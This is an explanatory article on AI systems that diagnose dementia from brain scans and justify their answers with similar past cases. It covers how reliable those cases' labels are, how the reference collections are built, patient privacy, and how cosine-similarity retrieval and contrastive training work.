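# Explaining AI diagnoses of neurodegenerative disease with similar past cases, and whether clinicians can check them

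## Dementia diagnosis from brain scans and explanation by similar cases

Dementia is a decline in memory, reasoning or other mental abilities severe enough to interfere with daily life. Several brain diseases cause it, and doctors usually order a brain scan to help work out which one a patient has. Researchers have trained many AI systems to read these scans. Some support their diagnosis with reference cases, which are similar-looking scans from past patients, each shown with its diagnosis and a description. In principle, a clinician can compare the scans and judge whether to believe the AI's answer.

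### The diseases and the scans

The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and that Alzheimer's disease contributes to 60–70% of cases (*Dementia*, 2026). *Dementia*, an overview from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), describes the main types. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid clumps between brain cells while another, tau, forms tangles inside them. Lewy body dementia involves clumps of a third protein, alpha-synuclein, and patients may hallucinate, have episodes of confusion and move stiffly, as people with Parkinson's disease do. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain, and often changes behaviour or language while memory is still fairly good. All three are neurodegenerative, meaning that nerve cells gradually die. Vascular dementia is caused by strokes or diseased blood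 vessels that deprive the brain of blood, but it resembles the others enough that a doctor or an AI system has to consider it alongside them.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the brain's structure. Clinicians first use it to exclude other causes of the symptoms, such as a tumour or bleeding under the skull, according to *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 statement by Belgian experts. They then check which parts of the brain have shrunk. Shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe (MTL atrophy) is typical of Alzheimer's disease; this region includes the hippocampus and matters for memory. Clinicians also look for white matter hyperintensities (WMH), bright patches that often reflect disease of the small blood vessels.

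FDG-PET shows how much glucose each part of the brain uses. The patient is injected with a radioactive form of glucose, and damaged regions take up less of it. Gil, Naik and colleagues (2026) describe the textbook patterns in *PET-based molecular imaging in neurodegeneration and dementia*. In Alzheimer's disease, uptake falls in the parietal lobe, the back of the temporal lobe and two regions near the midline, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate gyrus. In frontotemporal disease, it falls in the frontal lobe and the front of the temporal lobe. The pattern in dementia with Lewy bodies is similar to that in Alzheimer's disease, except that uptake also falls in the occipital lobe at the back of the head and the posterior cingulate gyrus is spared.

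### Why a scan seldom settles the matter

Real patients fit these patterns only loosely. In *Cerebrovascular and Alzheimer's disease biomarkers in dementia with Lewy bodies*, Rennie, Ekman and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 4,549 people from four European cohorts. They used standard visual rating scales to compare how often each sign appeared with each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | MTL atrophy beyond the limit for age | High WMH load |
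|---|---|---|
| No cognitive impairment | 21% | 14% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 41% | 26% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 61% | 27% |
| Dementia with Lewy bodies | 48% | 43% |
| Parkinson's disease with dementia | 45% | 31% |
| Vascular dementia | 57% | 62% |
| Mixed dementia | 66% | 51% |

MTL atrophy separates patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people reasonably well, but hardly separates them from patients with vascular dementia (61% against 57%). WMH separate the two dementias better, though more than a quarter of the Alzheimer's patients also had a high load. The real overlap could be a little larger, because the diagnosing doctors had seen the scans. Rennie and colleagues consider that risk low, since the final diagnosis was based on clinical judgement and long cognitive tests.

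The medial temporal lobe also shrinks for reasons other than Alzheimer's disease. *Medial temporal lobe atrophy is associated with age and pathologies* (van Westen, Stomrud and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,800 people and found more atrophy with age, even after allowing for amyloid, tau and Lewy body disease. White matter hyperintensities statistically accounted for 30–42% of the link with age. In the study's larger cohort, the cut-off that clinicians commonly use wrongly flagged only 1% of unimpaired people without amyloid, but it caught just 24% of impaired people with amyloid. A lower cut-off caught 57% and wrongly flagged 12%. Some people with Alzheimer's disease also keep a fairly normal hippocampus, a variant that *Congruency between publicly available pictorial displays of medial temporal lobe atrophy* (2025) mentions as a complication when rating scans by eye.

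FDG-PET has a better reputation. Gil and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 73% for telling Alzheimer's disease from other dementias. Rabaneda-Lombarte, Ferrari-Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world comparison of brain [18F]FDG-PET imaging with CSF Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, compared the routine PET reports of 360 memory-clinic patients in Boston with amyloid and tau levels in their spinal fluid. The reports described an Alzheimer's pattern in only 48% of the patients whose spinal fluid indicated the disease, and in 11% of those whose fluid did not. The 48% may be low for patients in general, because the study counted inconclusive reports as misses and because patients who need both tests are probably harder cases than most, though these are also the cases where a clinician would want help.

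In *Comparative Study on Multimodal Imaging Applications in Dementia with Lewy Bodies* (2025), 10 of 40 patients also lacked the typical FDG-PET pattern. Readers don't always agree on which pattern a scan shows. In *Clinical and molecular correlates of limbic age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy (LATE) 18F-FDG-PET pattern* (2025), two raters agreed on the category for 60% of scans from people with mild memory impairment.

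Many patients have several diseases at once. Dugger, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropathology in a diverse cohort of oldest‐old*, examined the brains of 124 people who had died after the age of 90. About 69% had three or more kinds of damage. Yet 52 of the 124 had normal cognition at their last assessment, so even damage confirmed at autopsy does not necessarily impair cognition. People over 90 are an extreme group, but mixtures are common in younger patients too. *The pathophysiology of mixed Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia* (2025) cites an autopsy study in which 38% of elderly patients with dementia had both Alzheimer's disease and diseased blood vessels, so a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease would be correct but incomplete for these patients.

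Early disease is even harder to detect on a scan. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026), a review of 278 AI studies, reports that amyloid levels in the spinal fluid can become abnormal 20–25 years before symptoms. Brain shrinkage begins later and stays slight for a long time. In *Limited utility of imaging-based (N) markers*, Kuroda, Mori and colleagues (2025) studied 36 patients with mild cognitive impairment, the stage at which a person has measurable problems but still manages daily life. MRI showed abnormal atrophy of the medial temporal lobe in 8 of the 22 patients who had Alzheimer's pathology and in 11 of the 14 who did not. The patients were too few and too old, at 80 on average, to show that atrophy counts against Alzheimer's disease, but atrophy did not help to identify the disease in this group.

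Clinicians therefore combine the scan with the patient's history, cognitive tests and laboratory results, and often follow the patient over time. Even then, according to NINDS, in many cases doctors cannot tell exactly which type of dementia a person has.

### How a neural network classifies a scan

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable settings called weights. The scan enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer of the network combines the values from the layer before it, and the last layer produces one score per diagnosis, which a final step converts into percentages. During training, a program feeds the network scans with known diagnoses, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many thousands of times, and nobody specifies that the hippocampus matters.

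The network outputs something like "Alzheimer's disease, 87%", which a clinician may disagree with but can't check, because it doesn't include the findings behind the diagnosis. The network could have relied on a shrunken hippocampus, or on an irrelevant feature that happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training scans.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this second possibility in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They trained a network on 990 scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Before training, researchers commonly use software to delete everything outside the brain, which is called skull-stripping. The network was right about 82% of the time with stripped scans and about 71% with unstripped scans. The team then turned the stripped scans into pure black and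 white, which removes nearly all the texture of the tissue. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%, depending on the brightness cutoff they used. Heat maps of the network's decisions highlighted the outline of the brain, which the stripping software had drawn.

The brain's outline can be informative, since a shrinking brain changes shape. But a network that relies on an edge made by one piece of software may fail in a hospital that uses another, and its percentages would not reveal this. Testing on patients from elsewhere could, but only about 4% of the studies that Menezes and colleagues reviewed had done so with a truly independent group.

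### Four kinds of explanation

Researchers have tried several ways to make AI diagnoses checkable. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) distinguishes between methods that analyse a trained network from outside and networks designed so that the explanation is part of the decision. Four kinds of explanation matter most for dementia scans.

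A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions said to have influenced a prediction. It is easy to add to a finished network and easy to look at, but it doesn't show why a region mattered. If the hippocampus is highlighted, the model might have responded to shrinkage or to blur. The location is often doubtful too. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested heat maps on brain tumours whose locations experts had marked. The tumour filled 1.6% of the image on average, and the most widely used family of maps put roughly 0.4% to 10% of their heat inside it. When a map misses the tumour, the map may be misrepresenting a sound decision, or the model may have relied on the wrong region. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what determined the model's answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that even a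 faithful map can be clinically uninformative when the model relies on something that merely accompanies the disease.

Prototypes are typical images, or parts of images, that a model learns in training and compares with new scans. *PIME* (2026) applies the idea to brain activity measured by MRI, and *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification* (De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to structural MRI and the patient's age. The comparison produces the diagnosis, so the explanation is part of the decision. However, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) notes that the prototype images can have low resolution because they are enlarged from a compressed internal version of the image. Such a prototype also doesn't show a specific patient, so a clinician can't look up the patient's outcome.

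Retrieval means searching a stored set of reference cases for the few most similar to the new scan. *VisTA* (2025) describes one such system for Alzheimer's disease. It argues that explanations added after a prediction may not match how the model reached it, and that finding similar cases and describing abnormalities is closer to clinical reasoning.

Written reasons are sentences such as "marked MTL atrophy, few WMH, consistent with Alzheimer's disease". A clinician can check each claim against the scan, which is harder to do with a heat map. But a program that writes fluent medical prose can give a plausible reason for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one. Patrício and colleagues also cite an earlier review that criticizes researchers for still grading such text with general-purpose language metrics. These mostly measure overlap with human wording, so a report that names the wrong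 disease can still score well if most of its words match those of a correct report.

### What "similar" means to a computer

Comparing two scans point by point works badly because heads differ in size and scanners produce images of different brightness. Retrieval systems compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a scan or a text. The network is trained to give similar items similar numbers. People usually cannot say what an individual number means.

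An embedding is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Cosine similarity is a score from -1 to 1 for how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, even though one arrow is twice as long. (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 0.8, while (1, 2) and (-1, -2) point in opposite directions and score -1. *REMEMBER* (2025), a retrieval system for several kinds of dementia, computes this score between the new scan and every reference case, then picks the cases with the highest scores. Some case always has the highest score, even if nothing in the collection resembles the patient.

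*REMEMBER* presents retrieval as a reflection of how clinicians compare a new case with cases they know. Dementia specialists do work by comparison. They grade MTL atrophy from 0 to 4 with the help of published example pictures, and software for FDG-PET compares a patient's scan with scans of healthy people of the same age. Retrieval also appeals in medicine because clinicians can look at two scans side by side without training in machine learning. However, a retrieved scan may come with little more than a label, while a doctor who remembers a past patient also remembers the symptoms and how things turned out.

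### Three questions for the clinician

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has a shrunken hippocampus, and an AI diagnoses Alzheimer's disease and shows three past patients with the same diagnosis. There are three questions to settle before she or her doctor relies on those cases.

The three retrieved cases may all have a hippocampus like the patient's, but so do many patients with vascular dementia. The useful comparison is on signs that distinguish vascular dementia from the proposed diagnosis, such as white matter hyperintensities (WMH). A high cosine similarity does not guarantee a match on those signs, because the embedding may reflect age, head shape or the make of scanner. A clinician can compare some of the signs by eye if the display includes the images that show them.

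Whether the diagnosis attached to each case is right depends on the reference standard, which is the evidence for accepting it as true. This evidence may be expert opinion, follow-up, biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as amyloid in the spinal fluid) or autopsy. To check the diagnosis, a doctor has to know where it came from and whether anyone looked for a second disease, because studying the scan more closely won't show this.

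A system can classify a scan by one process and retrieve similar cases by another, and the display would look the same as if the cases had determined the diagnosis. Finding out whether they did requires an experiment, such as swapping the cases and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

The cases of three well-matched patients with autopsy-confirmed Alzheimer's disease are some evidence about the woman's brain, even if the AI never used them. But if it didn't use them, they don't show how it reached its diagnosis, and a doctor who assumed they did would be trusting a process that nobody had checked.

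## Building the collection of reference cases

Autopsy-confirmed cases are scarce. Researchers train and test most dementia models on doctors' diagnoses of living patients, as *Deep learning for risk-based stratification of cognitively impaired individuals* notes. *VisTA* and *REMEMBER*, which come from largely the same team, both use the MINDset reference collection. *REMEMBER* describes its cases as "human-validated" and "confirmed", which could mean that a pathologist examined the brain or that a doctor checked an image against its caption and agreed.

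### What MINDset contains

MINDset holds 170 MRI images. Each is a single two-dimensional picture, whereas a scanner produces a stack of slices. The team took the images from textbooks, journal articles and two teaching websites, Radiopaedia and the Radiology Assistant. Each image has a written description and is labelled with a type of dementia and an abnormality type. The four abnormality types are normal, MTL atrophy, WMH and "other atrophy", meaning shrinkage elsewhere in the brain. The team concentrated on MTL atrophy. *VisTA* used 120 images for training and kept 50 for testing. *REMEMBER* gives 150 as the number of training images, but if the same 50 were still the test set, the total would be 200 rather than 170.

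*REMEMBER* also converts the labels into stock sentences for training. Every image labeled "Alzheimer's disease" gets the same sentence about "characteristic patterns of brain atrophy". Images of any other dementia get a sentence about structural abnormalities that point to, for example, vascular dementia or dementia with Lewy bodies. Since these sentences come from the labels, they add no evidence that the labels are right.

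They may not match the scan. Barkhof and Smithuis (2026) write in the Radiology Assistant's guide *Dementia - Role of MRI* that MRI is typically normal in dementia with Lewy bodies. That may be too strong, given how often Rennie and colleagues found MTL atrophy in such patients. But if a patient's scan does look normal, the network would learn to connect a normal-looking scan with a sentence about abnormalities.

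### What the expert could check

One neuroimaging specialist checked all the entries, comparing the descriptions with diagnostic guidelines and the abnormality types with the features in the images. This should catch most captions that don't match their image, such as "MTL atrophy" on a scan where the hippocampus hasn't shrunk. But because only one specialist checked the entries, it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

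The specialist could not establish which disease the patient had, because MTL atrophy also occurs in other dementias. A specialist who sees a shrunken hippocampus under the label "Alzheimer's disease" can say that it fits the label, but would say the same if the patient actually had vascular dementia. The dementia labels in MINDset are therefore only as reliable as their sources.

Those sources vary, and one of them, Radiopaedia, asks contributors to grade the certainty of every diagnosis (*Diagnostic certainty*). "Probable" means that the diagnosis is more than 90% likely but not established. "Almost certain" includes cases where the contributor noted that pathology proved the diagnosis but no longer has the report. "Certain" requires direct proof or an appearance that only one disease can produce. MTL atrophy doesn't qualify, because more than one disease can cause it. The MINDset entries,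 as *VisTA* describes them, don't include this grade. Keeping it would have taken little work and would have let a clinician looking at a retrieved case tell a probable diagnosis from a proven one.

A single picture showing one type of abnormality can also leave out others that the patient has. According to Barkhof and Smithuis, most patients with vascular disease and dementia also have Alzheimer's disease, and vascular dementia by itself is uncommon. Radiologists rate MTL atrophy on coronal slices, which show the brain from the front, and WMH on transverse slices from a different type of MRI. An image of MTL atrophy may therefore come from a patient with extensive WMH that the image can't show.

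Published images are also clearer than most patients' scans. Radiopaedia's *Case publishing guidelines* tell contributors that the abnormality should be easy to see, with the best possible brightness and contrast. Textbook authors presumably choose pictures in much the same way. An ordinary patient's scan may be blurred by movement or show only slight atrophy.

*VisTA* gives an example of what can happen with a collection of clear examples. For an image with obvious MTL atrophy, the three best matches had cosine similarities of about 0.96. For an image with mild MTL atrophy, the best match was an unrelated WMH case at 0.57, followed by two normal brains at 0.47 and 0.45, and the system classified the brain as normal. Two images are weak evidence, but such a collection would probably work worst on mild disease.

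### Ranking the reference standards

The evidence for a diagnosis can be much stronger than one reader's opinion. The table lists reference standards roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Reference standard | What the label rests on | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reader's opinion | A specialist looks at the scan | Different diseases can look alike, and another reader may disagree |
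| Expert consensus | Several specialists agree | They see the same evidence, so they can make the same mistake |
| Clinical follow-up | The patient's later course fits the diagnosis | Some diseases cause similar symptoms until death |
| Biomarkers | PET, spinal fluid or blood shows a disease protein | The protein may not be the cause of the symptoms, and a second disease may go unnoticed |
| Autopsy | A pathologist examines the brain | The scan may be years older, and damage doesn't always cause symptoms |

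In *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in clinical radiology, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) call for retrieved cases to have documented follow-up and a diagnosis confirmed by tissue, genetic testing or another accepted method. They warn that without these, even the most similar-looking case can mislead. A MINDset case would meet this standard only if its original source happened to include that confirmation and follow-up. Although 48% of European radiologists in one survey used AI of some kind, Spada and colleagues report that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology, which they attribute partly to the lack of curated databases with verified diagnoses.

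Follow-up matters because doctors sometimes revise their diagnoses. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital diagnoses with autopsies for 455 people from a brain bank in Munich. Where the dates were available, people with Lewy body disease got their first diagnosis an average of 3.3 years after the first symptom, and the correct one after 5.8 years. For Alzheimer's disease, the gap between the first diagnosis and the correct one was 0.2 years. If a hospital adds cases to a collection at the first diagnosis and never updates them, this will reduce the accuracy of the labels more for Lewy body disease than for Alzheimer's disease.

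### How often clinical diagnoses are wrong

In the Munich study, doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in 77.3% of the people whose autopsy showed it (the sensitivity) and had avoided the diagnosis in 89.5% of the people who had something else (the specificity). Autopsy confirmed 75% of the 136 clinical diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease. Sensitivity was only 53% for frontotemporal dementia and 35% for corticobasal degeneration, a rare disease that affects movement and thinking.

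These numbers probably overstate the doctors' accuracy. When a patient had received several diagnoses over the years, Vöglein and colleagues counted the correct one if there was one. Their comparison group also included people with Huntington's disease and motor neuron disease, whom few doctors would confuse with Alzheimer's patients, and it left out people whose main disease was vascular. But the autopsies ended in 2017, before biomarker tests became common, so doctors may do better today.

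Specificity depends heavily on which other diseases are in the group. In *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, specificity was only 47% and sensitivity was 83% among 287 people with dementia. About a quarter of these people had only vascular dementia, and doctors had often diagnosed them with Alzheimer's disease.

Even specialist centres make many diagnostic mistakes. Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,363 autopsies from research centres across the United States in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia*. Of the 4,557 people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia, 20.2% had too little Alzheimer's pathology to support it. The share was 23.8% when symptoms began at 65 or later and 6.9% when they began earlier. About 69% of everyone in the study had Alzheimer's pathology by the same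 measure, so the diagnosis raised the probability of having it only from 69% to 80%.

Diagnoses in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), whose scans many AI researchers use, have a similar error rate. Of the 91 autopsied participants who had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia, 19 had little or no Alzheimer's pathology, according to *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core*.

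With an error rate of one in five, about half of all sets of three Alzheimer's cases would contain at least one wrong label if the errors were independent (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). They probably aren't, because retrieval selects brains that look alike. If a patient's hippocampus has shrunk for a reason other than Alzheimer's, the system may retrieve past patients who had the same unrecognized disease and were all labeled "Alzheimer's disease". Three matching labels would then look to the clinician like strong support for a wrong diagnosis.

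### When a patient has more than one disease

Many labels are incomplete rather than wrong. In the US data, 35% of people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia had LATE, a disease that can closely mimic Alzheimer's. In LATE, the protein TDP-43 builds up in the medial temporal lobe. Between 36% and 40% of people in the Alzheimer's groups had Lewy bodies. In the Brazilian study, pathologists diagnosed at least one other disease in 61 of the 132 people with Alzheimer's disease.

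Doctors seldom recognize such combinations. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* compared diagnoses with autopsies at several stages of dementia. At the mild stage, 461 people had both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease. Doctors had recorded both for 27 of them and Alzheimer's disease alone for 371.

Whether the label "Alzheimer's disease" is correct for those 371 people depends partly on how it is defined. The study counted it as wrong, so only 51% of the Alzheimer's diagnoses at this stage were correct. If the label only has to mean that Alzheimer's disease was present, the study's data put the figure at 88%.

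The looser definition might be enough for a doctor considering an anti-amyloid drug. But Barkhof and Smithuis warn that patients with dementia with Lewy bodies are sensitive to standard antipsychotics and should not receive them, so a missing Lewy body diagnosis can be dangerous. A reference case would be more useful if it listed each disease separately, with the evidence for it, and distinguished "absent" from "not tested".

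### Biomarkers and the new definitions

Doctors can measure amyloid and tau in living patients with PET scans or spinal fluid tests, and blood tests are making this much easier. *Plasma p-tau217 as a two-cutoff approach to improve tau-PET screening* cites a study of one such blood test, which measures a form of tau called p-tau217. A randomly chosen person with tau on PET will have a higher blood level of p-tau217 than a randomly chosen person without it about 94% of the time.

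These tests have also changed what counts as Alzheimer's disease. The US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association revised their criteria in 2024, and one abnormal "Core 1" biomarker is now enough for the diagnosis, even without symptoms. The Core 1 biomarkers listed in *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer’s disease* include amyloid PET, certain measurements in spinal fluid and validated blood tests such as p-tau217.

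The International Working Group, a rival panel of experts, also requires compatible symptoms. It classifies people with an abnormal biomarker but normal cognition as only "at risk", partly because not all of them will develop symptoms, as *From clinical judgment to biology* explains. *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease* (Terman, 2026) connects the dispute to the long gap between the first abnormal biomarkers and the first symptoms.

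The dispute affects the labels in a reference collection. Suppose a healthy volunteer has a normal-looking MRI and an abnormal blood test. One hospital could store the scan as "Alzheimer's disease" and another as "normal, at risk". If a collection combined the two hospitals' cases without recording which definition each had used, similar brains would have different labels for no medical reason. Storing the test result and the symptoms separately would avoid this and allow the labels to be updated if the definition changed again.

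An MRI alone doesn't establish Alzheimer's disease under either definition. *Guidelines for the use and interpretation of Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, which summarizes the 2024 categories for doctors in Brazil, lists both structural MRI and FDG-PET as non-specific markers of nerve damage. WMH and infarcts count as markers of vascular disease, and alpha-synuclein, the protein in Lewy bodies, has its own category. Collections can therefore use these existing categories to record several diseases in one patient.

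Biomarkers would change many existing labels. In *The two cut‐offs approach for plasma p‐tau217 in detecting Alzheimer's disease*, 45 of 87 patients clinically diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment had an abnormal Core 1 biomarker and the other 42 did not. Trudel and colleagues scanned 32 living patients with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia and found both amyloid and tau in 78%. A hospital can call its patients back for a blood test, but most of MINDset's cases are anonymous patients from textbooks, so their labels can't be improved this way.

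An 80-year-old can test positive for amyloid and still have memory problems that come mostly from LATE or strokes. Autopsy is better at finding such combinations, but few scans come from people who had one. *Deep learning for risk-based stratification* had autopsy measurements for only 39 to 46 people in its external dataset, depending on the measure. Because autopsy data are so scarce, some researchers try to spread autopsy labels to other scans.

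### What is missing from the collection

A system can retrieve only the cases in its collection, however good their labels are. *VisTA* describes a noisy image of a normal brain whose best match had a similarity of just 0.52. The system misread the image as showing WMH and predicted a dementia other than Alzheimer's disease with a probability of 57%. *VisTA* attributes the poor match to a lack of similar images in the collection, MINDset. MINDset does contain normal brains, so it probably lacked a poor-quality scan of one. Coverage therefore depends on the range of image quality in the collection as well as the range of diseases.

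These collections cover rare diseases poorly. *VisTA*'s results imply that its 50 test images included 26 of Alzheimer's disease, 10 without dementia and 14 of all other dementias. If the 120 training images have the same mix, only about 34 of them cover vascular dementia, Lewy body dementia, frontotemporal dementia and everything rarer. *REMEMBER* acknowledges that some of its classes have fewer than 20 training examples and that poor coverage can lead to worse predictions.

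Some forms of Alzheimer's disease are also rare. Of the 6,363 cases Trudel and colleagues had, only 53 were posterior cortical atrophy, which mainly affects visual and spatial abilities, and 59 were logopenic aphasia, which affects language. Autopsy found Alzheimer's pathology in 96% and 92% of these cases, respectively, compared with 80% of people with the usual memory-led form, so the rare cases would have the most reliable labels.

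Barkhof and Smithuis note that younger patients with Alzheimer's disease may have shrinkage in the parietal lobe and a normal medial temporal lobe. If the only Alzheimer's cases in the collection are older patients with a small hippocampus, a search for a 58-year-old with posterior cortical atrophy could return scans of healthy people.

Age affects how to read a match even when the disease is the same. Under Barkhof and Smithuis's cut-offs, an average MTL atrophy score of 1.5 is abnormal before age 75 but not after. *REMEMBER* leaves age, sex, ethnicity, medical history and cognitive scores to future work. A 60-year-old's scan could therefore match that of a healthy 80-year-old, and the system would lack the information to detect the problem.

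The mix of diseases that cause dementia differs between populations. Barkhof and Smithuis, who work in the Netherlands, call pure vascular dementia uncommon, but it accounted for about a quarter of the people with dementia in the Brazilian autopsy study. A collection that suits patients in Amsterdam could therefore have far too few vascular cases for patients in Brazil. US data are also biased, because the centres that contribute to the national Alzheimer's database are university hospitals, mostly in cities, according to *Characteristics of patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer’s disease and their medication use*.

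If all the frontotemporal cases in the collection came from one hospital, a search might find them because of that hospital's scanner rather than the disease. Spada and colleagues recommend building collections from several institutions, with verified diagnoses and long follow-up.

A strict reference standard makes good coverage difficult. The Munich brain bank's 1,310 autopsies between 1993 and 2017 yielded only 20 usable cases of corticobasal degeneration. Brain donors also tend to have advanced disease when they die, while a memory clinic most needs examples of early disease. The collection may have to accept weaker evidence to cover some kinds of cases. This seems reasonable if the clinician can see how weak the evidence is and the system can report that it found no similar case.

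### Showing one patient's scan in another's report

A larger collection means more patients whose scans strangers will see. Radiopaedia doesn't require a patient's consent if the contributor removes identifying details and follows the local hospital's rules. *Patient confidentiality*, a page from the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh, quotes similar guidance from the UK's medical regulator that anonymous information is enough for most teaching, and that doctors should usually ask for explicit consent if they can't make it anonymous. But supporting another patient's diagnosis is not teaching, and people who agreed to appear in a textbook may not have expected their scans to be used this way.

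A three-dimensional head scan can identify a patient even after the name is removed, because software can reconstruct the face from it. Radiology Today reports an experiment with 84 volunteers in which face recognition software, given a person's photograph, ranked the correct MRI first for 70 people and in the top five for 80. Finding one person among millions would be harder than in this small group, but someone who already suspected whose scan it was could check by comparing it with a photograph.

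MINDset's single brain slices help protect patients' privacy because they don't show a recognizable face. *REMEMBER* proposes using full three-dimensional scans to improve diagnosis, which would make faces recognizable again. Defacing software can remove or blur the face, although Radiology Today cautions that this may not fully prevent identification. Skull-stripping also removes the face, but it could lead a model to use the shortcut that Tinauer and colleagues found.

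The details accompanying an image can also identify a patient. Radiopaedia asks contributors to remove dates, crop out any text in the image and round adults' ages to the nearest five years. It warns that a rare condition, or even a common one in a small population, may be enough to identify someone. Spada and colleagues add that a series of scans over time is easier to trace to a patient than a single scan. They cite methods that delete the dates but keep the intervals between scans, so that a clinician can still see how fast the disease progressed.

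Another proposal is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared network on its own patients' scans and sends out only the changes to the network's weights. Spada and colleagues caution that an attacker may be able to reconstruct patients' images from these changes. Federated learning also protects scans only during training, and clinicians need to see a reference case to use it. A hospital could limit its reference cases to its own archive, but a small hospital may never have had a patient with corticobasal degeneration.

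## How a system finds similar scans

The cases a retrieval system returns depend on how its developers trained the network that computes the embeddings, so two systems can return different patients from the same collection.

### From a new scan to a ranked list

A system first has to make the new scan comparable with the stored ones. *NeuroCBIR* (Nieto-del-Amor, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches three-dimensional MRI scans. It removes the skull, evens out the brightness, fits the brain to a standard template and crops the image to a fixed size. *REMEMBER* takes a single slice of 224 by 224 pixels, which needs less preparation.

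A network called an encoder then turns the scan into an embedding. REMEMBER's embeddings have 512 numbers, while NeuroCBIR reduces nearly 5.9 million brightness values to 32. The encoder discards most of the scan's detail at this step, and its training determines what it keeps.

Both systems encode their reference cases in advance, so they only have to encode the new scan when searching. On a four-core processor, NeuroCBIR encodes a whole brain in about 19 seconds and searches its more than 26,000 stored embeddings in less than a hundredth of a second. A hospital can add a reference case by encoding it, without retraining the network.

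The search itself consists of computing the cosine similarity between the new scan and each stored case:

sim(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

Here q is the embedding of the new scan (the query) and r is the embedding of a reference case. To get q · r, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. ‖q‖ and ‖r‖ are the lengths of q and r, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the embedding's squared numbers.

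Suppose the embeddings had only three numbers and the query was (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3. The collection contains three cases:

| Reference case | Embedding | q · r | ‖q‖ ‖r‖ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.89 |
| B | (4, 4, 7) | 26 | 3 × 9 = 27 | 0.96 |
| C | (1, −2, 2) | 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.44 |

The system sorts the cases by score and returns the top k. With k = 2, it returns B and then A. B comes first even though A's numbers are closer to the query's, because cosine similarity ignores length. REMEMBER uses k = 3, so it would also return C, despite its low score.

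### Training the encoder with text

*VisTA* starts from BiomedCLIP, an existing network trained on 15 million biomedical images with accompanying text. BiomedCLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each ends in a layer called a projection head, which gives image and text embeddings the same number of entries so the system can compute the cosine similarity between an image and a sentence. Without further training, BiomedCLIP picked the right abnormality type for 26% of VisTA's test images, about the same as guessing among four types.

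The VisTA team therefore trained the network further on MINDset, which researchers call fine-tuning. To measure the error that training reduces, they used a contrastive loss. VisTA's formula is:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp(sim(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) )

N is the number of image–text pairs in a batch, the group that the network processes together. The embedding of image i is vᵢ, and the embedding of its matching text is tᵢ. The sum over j runs through all N texts in the batch, including the matching one. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive and magnifies the differences between them. The smaller the temperature, τ, the more a small difference in similarity counts. The fraction is the matching text's share of the total score. If the share is 100%, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as the share falls, and the formula averages it over the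 batch.

For example, in a batch of two pairs, an image might score 0.9 with its own text and 0.4 with the other. If τ is 0.1, its own text's share is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁴), or 99.3%, and the penalty is 0.007. If the two scores were swapped, the share would be 0.7% and the penalty 5.0. Training would then move the image towards its own text and away from the other.

### What the four fixed texts do

VisTA's main version uses only four texts: "Normal", "Medial Temporal Lobe Atrophy", "White Matter Hyperintensities" and "Other Atrophy". Every image labelled with medial temporal lobe atrophy has the same text, so training pulls these images towards the same point. Although the loss never compares two images directly, these images also end up close to each other, so the system counts scans in the same category as similar.

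Two images in a batch often have the same label and therefore identical texts, but the formula still counts each one's text as a wrong answer for the other. This keeps the loss from reaching zero, but training still pulls each image toward the text for its own label. The network learns much the same thing as an ordinary classifier with four categories.

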